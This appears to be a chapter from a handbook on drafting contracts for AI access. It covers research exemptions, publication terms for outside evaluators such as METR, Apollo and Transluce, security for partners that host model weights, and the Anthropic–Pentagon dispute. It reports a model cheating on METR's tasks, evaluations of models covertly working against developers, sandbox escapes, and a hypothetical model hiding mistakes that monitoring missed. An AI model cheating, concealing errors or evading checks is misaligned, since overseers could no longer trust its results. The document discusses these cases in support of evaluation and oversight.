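Companies have mostly expanded rewards for particular discoveries. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that aren't security flaws. According to SecurityBrief US, it excludes jailbreaks with no clear safety impact, such as one that only makes the model rude. Anthropic runs an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A bounty authorises researchers to look for the faults the company lists, so it is little help to someone studying political bias or bad medical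 advice.

The most complete ready-made text comes from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other businesses. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service. It also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections, and to make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sues. Adoption is optional, and HackerOne (2026) named Anthropic as a customer at the launch but did not list it as an adopter.

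The statement has two gaps that a drafter should close. It covers research "reported to us while this program is active", which, read strictly, excludes someone who is still testing or who found nothing worth reporting. It also contains no promise about accounts. This matters because a researcher with lawful access is more likely to lose an account than to be sued under the anti-hacking and digital-lock laws that worried Longpre and colleagues, which give a developer little basis for suing such a researcher.

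### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Developers object that criminals would claim the same protection. A person planning an attack and a person testing for one may send identical prompts, and anyone can say they are doing research. OpenAI gives this as a reason for vetting users in biology, where its checks are meant to separate credible users from people with no scientific need. Losing an account also does little to deter false claims if the person can open another, and Anthropic reports that companies copying its models have used thousands of fake accounts.

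Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would get none. This reply works well for lawsuits, since a developer loses little by waiting for the facts before it sues. It works less well for suspensions. If a model is explaining how to make a pathogen more contagious, the developer has to act before it knows who is asking, because it can't take the answer back.

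For the most dangerous subjects, someone should check the researcher first. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could do this instead of the company, each approving its own researchers and taking responsibility for misuse traced to its access keys. They concede that a company might choose only a few convenient partners. For other subjects, a fair appeal after a suspension should be enough. An agreement with named researchers avoids most of the problem, because a stranger can't claim its protection without stealing a login.

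### Drafting a research exemption

For the twelve researchers in the running example, an exemption could read as follows.

1. **Scope.** "The people named in Schedule A may test any behaviour of the model from their registered accounts, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids. Bans on getting round safeguards, reverse engineering and training on outputs do not apply to this research. Nobody may use it to build a competing product or to test other people's systems without their permission."
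2. **Notice.** "The researchers will send a one-page description of each study before it starts. A study that seeks help with weapons or working attack software needs the developer's written approval. Other studies do not."
3. **Disclosure.** "The researchers will report a serious flaw within two working days of confirming it. They will keep the details needed to exploit it confidential for 90 days, or until the developer fixes it if that is sooner. They may publish other findings at any time."
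4. **Legal action.** "The developer will not sue or report anyone for research that follows these terms, whether or not it finds a flaw."
5. **Accounts.** "The developer may pause an account if it has specific grounds to suspect serious misuse. It must explain them within one working day. It must restore the account within five working days unless the independent reviewer named in Schedule B upholds the suspicion, and must extend the project by any time lost."
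6. **Records.** "Only the developer's security staff may read the researchers' prompts, and only to investigate suspected misuse."

The 90 days follow common practice for software flaws. A jailbreak may take longer to fix, because the developer might have to retrain the model, so the parties could let the reviewer extend the period once for a flaw that would help someone build a weapon. The reviewer also decides who is acting in good faith, instead of leaving this to the developer's "sole discretion", and Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important change. The agreement can borrow a standard for these decisions from HackerOne, whose guidance on security research refers such disagreements to common best practice. No exemption can protect the researchers from criminal law, which in some countries forbids generating certain images even for a test.

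The clause on accounts could matter as soon as the researchers begin their study of health rumours, because the model has to write 100 deliberately false answers. An automated filter could wrongly flag these as a disinformation campaign and lock a researcher's account on a Friday evening. Under the Early Access Terms, OpenAI would not have to explain the lockout or offer a way to regain access. Under the draft, the developer would have to give its reasons by the end of Monday, and the researcher could reply with the study description and the ethics committee's approval. Her eleven colleagues could keep working in the meantime.

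## Writing terms for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator needs much the same access as a researcher, but it judges the company that grants the access. That company controls the evidence and has an interest in the result. Whether the public can rely on the evaluation therefore depends on a few clauses that set what the evaluator may examine, who pays, who can change the report, and whether the evaluator may disclose the changes.

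Much of the public evidence about these clauses comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their models. In the second half of 2026, it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under different terms.

### OpenAI's right to approve a report

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR says OpenAI provided the finished model through an interface, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access is close to AL1, the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

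OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions or tone at their request. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

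An approval right matters because a company that can refuse approval could press an evaluator to lead with whichever result suited it. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust.

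There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but an informal understanding is weak protection. The people who gave the assurance may leave, and many commercial contracts state that the written text is the whole agreement, which can leave earlier assurances with no legal effect. The parties should put the understanding in the contract.

METR had used a better procedure a few months earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself. This lets a company control which of its secrets are published without asking it to approve the report's conclusions.

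### What the evaluator may examine

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model are too narrow. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise when it is being tested. Apollo says that tests of the final version could not have caught a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

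An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October. Shortly before, the company had pledged to use outside evaluators when it signed up to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks.

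"Employee-like" is a poor contract term because employees have different levels of access, as a receptionist and a training engineer do. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) offers a more useful comparison, reporting that METR's team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. An agreement could name such a team and give the evaluator the same permissions, with any exceptions listed in a schedule.

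In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give less access than that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the promise, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

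Each of the four has a defined subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions:

- **Apollo** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) and will set its own priorities within that run.
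- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce, the fourth, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent assessment.

A narrow scope is reasonable for a six-week project, as long as nobody presents the result as a judgement on the whole company. Transluce's terms deal with this well. Transluce may ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

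| | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The finished model, through an interface | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Four months; training, tests and internal use | Six weeks; selected models, tests and records |
| **Control of the report** | OpenAI must approve it | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports | Transluce has editorial control |
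| **What the company may remove** | Conclusions that depend on non-public information | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| **What the evaluator may say about it** | METR disclosed the approval requirement | That Anthropic removed material, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

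### Payment and choice of staff

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It relies mainly on donations and refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers. Transluce isn't charging OpenAI for its pilot either, though OpenAI will pay for computing and equipment.

Unpaid evaluators can still depend on a company. AI developers give METR free tokens, the units they use to bill for model use, and METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator that relies on free access for its daily work could lose that access by publishing unfavorable findings. The agreement should require the company to provide tokens for the evaluation separately from those for other work, in an amount fixed at the start, so that the company can't reduce them if it dislikes the early results.

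A rule against all payment would limit the field to organisations with generous donors. Anthropic's announcement sets a looser test, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. If a developer does pay, the contract should fix the fee in advance, make it payable whatever the findings, and require the report to disclose it.

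Staff can have conflicts too. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are fair, but the contract should rule out any others. Otherwise, a company could reject someone for being a known critic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These matter because a researcher who hopes to work at the company may be reluctant to embarrass it.

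### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The first public test of METR's position inside Anthropic was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff started work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced its new terms. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

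METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, including a disagreement with Anthropic that a company with a veto might have blocked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

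Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some removals were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

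Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why a trustworthy evaluator's verdict is not enough. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI evaluator therefore has to rely on judgement, unlike a financial auditor, who can check accounts against accepted rules. Other researchers can't improve on that judgement, or develop standards from it, if they never see the evidence.

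Removing a number can also make an accurate sentence misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording would also be true of a figure of 1.1, so its readers could not tell how close to two the estimate was.

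METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) judged a later set of redactions against four criteria. METR could make these judgments only because Anthropic had shown it the missing text. An evaluator that reviews a company's own report should therefore get both versions and the right to publish its opinion of the redactions.

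The wording of the redaction right also needs care. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the October terms let Anthropic require the removal of certain sensitive findings. METR's assessment describes a right to redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. A right limited to Anthropic's stated aim would be narrower, but it would still cover much of the evidence about how quickly a company improves its models. The contract therefore also needs a rule for what replaces redacted evidence, such as a range instead of an exact figure.

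### Unreleased models and staff interviews

Two of OpenAI's restrictions could keep important findings out of a report even without a redaction. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If that model deceives its users and the released ones don't, Transluce can't say so in the public report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. People with authority over the company will therefore have a chance to act on the findings, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether they do.

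Companies have a reason to protect unreleased models, since an early report could reveal a product or its abilities to competitors. A time limit on confidentiality would meet that concern. The contract could allow publication when the company releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first, and let the evaluator describe the behaviour without naming the model.

The other restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects against publishing a casual remark by someone who had the facts wrong. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but awkward account out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency"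 and treats them as essential to the agreement.

Requiring a company to answer a request for attestation within ten working days, and to give reasons if it refuses, would make it harder for the company to avoid disclosing an awkward fact by not replying. The agreement should also protect employees who speak honestly to an evaluator, because an engineer who expects trouble from a manager will say little, however good the publication clause is.

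### Access that the company can withdraw

SE Gyges, a critic of these arrangements, argued in September 2026 that access a company can revoke is no real check on that company. The company may never need to revoke it, because an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its language about the current one. Redaction notices would not reveal this, since they don't cover sentences the evaluator chose not to write.

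METR accepts part of this. After the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, it said that the public shouldn't rely on it for formal accountability, but that it was worthwhile to try out these arrangements without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR also questioned whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold, so revocable access doesn't always silence an evaluator. But METR had also called the risk low, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator says that a profitable model is too dangerous to release.

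A contract can discourage the company from withdrawing access early. It can fix the length of the project and limit early termination to listed grounds, such as a serious security breach. It can also let the evaluator finish its report from the evidence it already has and announce that the company ended its access. But no clause can stop the company from declining to renew the contract when it expires.

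### Agreements with government institutes

Government testing has also relied largely on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK institutes and several private evaluators. It also said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates.

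OpenAI added that it reports such findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, "where possible and relevant". A company that decides what is relevant can leave out an inconvenient result, so an institute should keep the right to publish its own summary. The company's cooperation is also voluntary, so if it imposes a pause, as Anthropic did after the UK institute's cyber tests, an institute without legal powers has to wait to be invited back.

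Government evaluators need some terms that private ones don't. The agreement should say whether a government institute may pass findings to regulators, police or intelligence agencies. If it may not, the developer will probably be more open, but the government may learn about a danger and be unable to act on it. An exception for serious threats to public safety would avoid this.

An institute can't promise complete secrecy, because freedom of information laws may oblige it to release records. Both US and UK law contain exemptions for trade secrets and some commercial information. The agreement can require the institute to tell the developer about a request and let the developer argue for an exemption.

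Private evaluators may have government ties. The UK institute partners with METR and funds it, and METR has a paid contract to assist the European AI Office. A developer can fairly ask for a clause specifying what METR may share with either body.

### The evaluator's own security

An evaluator with early access to several companies' models is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its keys for public models in March and used up a lot of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the intruders obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

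A security schedule could copy some of METR's working rules. At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can generate and see the model's answers (METR, 2026). Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, and each evaluation has its own restricted copy of the code. The schedule should also set a deadline for reporting a suspected breach, such as 24 hours, and let the evaluator publish an account of the incident later, as METR did.

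Evaluators must also protect outsiders from the model they are testing, as the unauthorised actions in the UK institute's tests showed. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. A contract for this kind of work should require the evaluator to:

- check before the first run that the model can't reach anything outside the test;
- keep internet access off unless both sides approve named destinations in writing;
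- have someone watching who can stop the run;
- tell the developer and anyone affected as soon as it discovers an escape.

The parties should divide liability according to who configured what. If the developer wrongly says that a safeguard is on, it should pay for the resulting harm. The evaluator should pay if it leaves a network connection open and harm results. A small nonprofit will need a cap on its liability or insurance to cover it, because otherwise only large firms could afford to sign.

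### What a contract cannot forbid

Some laws override confidentiality clauses, but they give evaluators limited help. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If a company omits notice of this protection from a consultant's confidentiality agreement, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act in a suit against that consultant. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule also forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to impede reports to the Commission about possible securities violations, which could matter if a company misled investors about safety.

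Both protections apply only when there may have been a violation of law. A model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law, and an evaluator who warns the public about it could be liable for breach of contract. The British whistleblowing statute voids clauses that stop workers from making protected disclosures, but it covers agreements between workers and their employers and does not clearly apply to a contract between an evaluator and a developer.

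An evaluator also cannot count on a judge to strike out a ban on publishing test results. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using a clause that forbade customers to publish reviews or test results without its consent. The decision was based on wording that could mislead customers about their legal rights. A clear ban negotiated by two organisations' lawyers would be much harder to challenge.

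### A publication clause

The evaluator therefore has to get its freedom to publish from the agreement itself. A clause could read as follows.

1. **Control.** "The evaluator decides the report's methods, conclusions and wording. The developer has no right to approve it."
2. **Review.** "The developer has ten working days to comment on a draft and request removals. After that the evaluator may publish everything the developer has not asked it to remove."
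3. **Removals.** "The developer may require removal only of personal data, information it has a legal duty to keep secret, details that would help someone cause serious harm, and unpublished technical information that would materially help another developer. It may not remove a conclusion, an estimate of risk or a level of confidence."
4. **Substitutes.** "In place of each removal the evaluator may publish the most informative description that protects the secret, such as a range or the type of evidence."
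5. **Disclosure.** "The evaluator may always state what kind of information the developer removed, why, and how far each conclusion depends on it. It may also state what access the developer refused or ended early."
6. **Disputes.** "The independent reviewer named in Schedule A will decide any dispute within ten working days. The disputed passage stays out until then."
7. **Delay.** "The developer may delay details of an unfixed flaw for up to 90 days if they would help someone cause serious harm. It may not delay a statement that the flaw exists."
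8. **Full copy.** "The developer's board will receive the complete report. Nothing in this agreement prevents anyone from reporting a suspected violation of law, or a serious threat to life, to a public authority."

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model hid its mistakes in 14 of 200 internal tasks, and that the company's monitoring system caught only five of the 14. The company wants the whole passage removed because both the model and the tasks are secret. Under Transluce's terms, it would succeed if the model were for internal use only. Under this clause, the company could remove the model's name and the task descriptions. If the exact counts would help a competitor, the evaluator could instead report that the model hid mistakes in 5% to 10% of tasks and that monitoring missed most of them. If the company argued that even this range reveals too much, the reviewer would have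 to decide within ten working days, while the evaluator published the rest of the report.

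## Writing terms for partners who run the weights

Some partners run a closed model (one whose weights the developer hasn't published) on machines the developer doesn't control. Cloud companies sell it to their own customers, device makers build it into products, and laboratories and armed forces run it on isolated networks. These partners build services and operations around the model, so they need protection against losing it suddenly. The developer needs to protect weights stored where it can't see them. Some partners are also far more powerful than the developer, which makes it harder to hold them to their promises.

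### What companies have disclosed

Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, has published summaries of its agreement with the company but not the contract itself. Under the October 2025 version (Microsoft, 2025), its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and cover models made after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

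The two companies put model weights in both categories. Weights counted as research if OpenAI intended the model only for internal use or research. Other weights did not count as research, and neither did the code for running and fine-tuning them. Rights to two similar files could therefore expire on different dates if OpenAI planned to use the files differently. A contract that needs this distinction should base it on something both sides can check, such as whether the developer has offered the model to customers by a stated date.

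The companies amended the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can now sell through any cloud. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone. This is true for the payments, which previously ran until the panel confirmed AGI. But Microsoft didn't mention the panel or the research methods in April, so outsiders can't tell whether declaring AGI would still end Microsoft's research rights.

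Apple and Google have disclosed less. In a joint statement in January 2026, they announced a multi-year deal under which Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple's AI features would keep running on its devices and on its server system, Private Cloud Compute. Apple necessarily holds the weights of any model it puts on a phone, but the companies didn't say whether it also holds Gemini's.

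OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists at two other national laboratories would share it, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. Google sells Gemini for customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, which can run without an outside connection. Google and Nvidia say that Nvidia's chips keep the model encrypted while it runs.

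More is public about Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, because Anthropic sued the US government. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic only supplies the model to the Department of Defense or a main contractor. It can't see the department's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model after delivery.

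| Partner | Who holds the weights | Who can see them | Who may modify them | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft has rights to them and runs the models on its cloud | Undisclosed | Its rights include fine-tuning code, which suggests that it may | Security terms; the research rights since April 2026 |
| Apple | Apple, for models on its devices | Undisclosed | Someone adapts Gemini for Apple, but the companies haven't said who | Whether Apple has a copy of Gemini itself |
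| Los Alamos | The model runs on the laboratory's supercomputer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nearly all the terms, including what happens at the end |
| Google Distributed Cloud customers | The customer's site holds an encrypted copy | The design aims to keep the customer from reading them | Depends on the contract | Individual contracts |
| Department of Defense (Claude Gov) | The department, its contractors and cloud providers | Not Anthropic, once it has delivered them | Anthropic can only supply a replacement model | The full contracts |

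These deals are poor templates because some of their terms are secret. A drafter can copy the idea of separate expiry dates from Microsoft's deal, but can't learn from any of the five how a partner must protect the weights.

### Security, sites and staff

A partner's government certifications may not show that it can protect the developer's weights. Before its dispute with the department, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and Claude was approved for the most demanding unclassified cloud work. These approvals show that a supplier can protect the government's information. The contract should therefore name a standard written for protecting weights, such as the SL5 standard, and specify who checks compliance.

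Hurel and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the least access they need, for a limited time. For a partner, this means a contract schedule that lists the approved buildings, machines and job roles. An engineer who restarts a server doesn't need permission to copy the model, and nobody should be able to export it alone. A device maker's schedule should also list which models may leave its servers, because every customer who buys a phone physically possesses the weights stored on it.

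### Encrypted execution

Encrypted execution lets a partner run weights that it can't read. It works in four steps:

1. The developer delivers an encrypted file.
2. When the partner starts the model, a protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built in at the factory.
3. The developer's server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software and, if it matches, sends the decryption key.
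4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the partner's administrators can't read.

If an administrator adds code that saves the decrypted weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the key. The method is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. So the contract should also require locked cabinets, tamper seals and a second person present during repairs.

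Expiring keys can help the developer enforce the end of the contract. Suppose a bank runs a model for fraud checks in its own data centre, and each key lasts 30 days. If the contract ends ten days after a renewal, the bank can run the model for at most 20 more days, even if it never deletes the file. But the developer could refuse to renew a key over a billing dispute, which would shut down the fraud checks. The bank should ask for 60 days' notice before the developer refuses a renewal, with an exception for suspected theft of the weights.

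An isolated military network can't contact the developer's server, so the customer would have to bring in new keys by hand or run its own key server. A defence department may also reject expiring keys because they would let a supplier disable the model during an operation.

### Export control

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it. The rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the most capable closed weights, then said in May that it would not enforce the rule. A contract should therefore cover later changes to export law as well as the rules in force at signing.

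According to RUSI, the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to cut off all its customers followed a disagreement about a possible security flaw and came three days after the company launched one of the two models concerned. A partner that runs its own copy could keep the model working after a similar order, but its staff might break the law by using it. The contract should say which side sorts staff by nationality, who pays while the model is unavailable, and whether the developer must challenge the order. Microsoft, for example, has promised European customers that it will go to court if a government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

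### A sale or a bankruptcy

A rival could get access to the weights by buying the partner. The contract should require the partner to give notice before a sale closes, and should let the developer suspend access or make the partner keep the buyer's staff away from the model. These terms should also cover large minority investments, since an investor with a board seat may learn a great deal without owning half the company.

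Many contracts end automatically if one side becomes insolvent, but US bankruptcy law often prevents such clauses from taking effect. A developer is safer with a right to suspend access when the partner misses a security inspection or dismisses the people who guard the weights, whatever its finances.

The developer could also go bankrupt. US law lets a licensee keep using licensed intellectual property, including trade secrets, if a bankrupt owner abandons the contract. But the licensee generally can't make the owner keep providing services, which may include issuing new keys. The bank in the example should have an independent agent hold a set of keys, with written instructions to release them if the developer stops operating.

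### Return or destruction

A partner with thousands of users can't delete a model immediately, so the contract needs a transition period as well as a deadline. During the transition, the partner may run the existing version but not start new projects. When the period ends, both sides should destroy every copy of the key that decrypts the weights. Any forgotten backup will then be unreadable, unless someone breaks the encryption or has already copied the decrypted weights.

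A laboratory is unlikely to return a disk from a classified network or let someone without a clearance inspect it, so the laboratory's staff will have to destroy it. The developer can ask to have one of its own cleared employees watch, or ask for a signed certificate that lists each machine.

### Two limits on military use

The US Department of Defense, also known since 2025 as the Department of War, started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave it looser terms than it gave commercial customers. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

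That autumn, while negotiating a wider deployment, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law predates what AI can do. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

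Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the department, later gave an example of what worried it. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. He described this as an "approval role" in military operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

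The distrust grew further when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports identifying the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

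On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally applied the label on 3 March and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the message "I think we are very close here."

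### Two laws and two rulings

The department had used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The court held that this means covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. It also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

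The other law is a 2018 statute on the security of federal purchasing. Congress assigned challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic.

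The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use, even with good motives, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The California court had given more weight to the fact that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

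The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for its opinions on AI. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" meant deceptive acts. She warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the department's demands and being called a security threat.

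On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, only the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

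Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newer models. According to the California court, news reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. RUSI notes that in June Trump said the company was no longer a national security threat.

### Binding a buyer more powerful than the seller

The government's best argument is that elected officials and the law set limits on the armed forces, and a company that answers to neither voters nor commanders shouldn't add its own. If every supplier did so, an officer might have to check several private rulebooks before using a system. A commander can't wait for a company to respond, and the department can't easily check whether a supplier in a bitter dispute has trained its next model to refuse certain work.

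Anthropic can reply that it had asked for nothing new. The department had accepted both bans for about two years, while praising the model and clearing the company for classified work. A manufacturer also knows where its product fails. And a buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, as Hegseth said the department could.

Anthropic has the better case on the punishment, since even the California court accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The government's worry about new versions is harder to dismiss, because a developer decides what it trains a model to refuse. But every company that sells a closed model makes that decision, so the worry doesn't explain why only Anthropic received the label.

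No court had to decide whether the department could break the two bans, because Anthropic didn't accuse it of doing so. Anthropic would probably have struggled to detect a breach. The California court described the bans as "a purely contractual limit" and said Anthropic could neither enforce them technologically nor directly see how the system was used. It also described the department's platform partners as the ones that had agreed to the policy, so Anthropic's first claim might have been against those companies. A company that sues the US government over a contract can usually win money, but not an order forcing the government to keep its promise.

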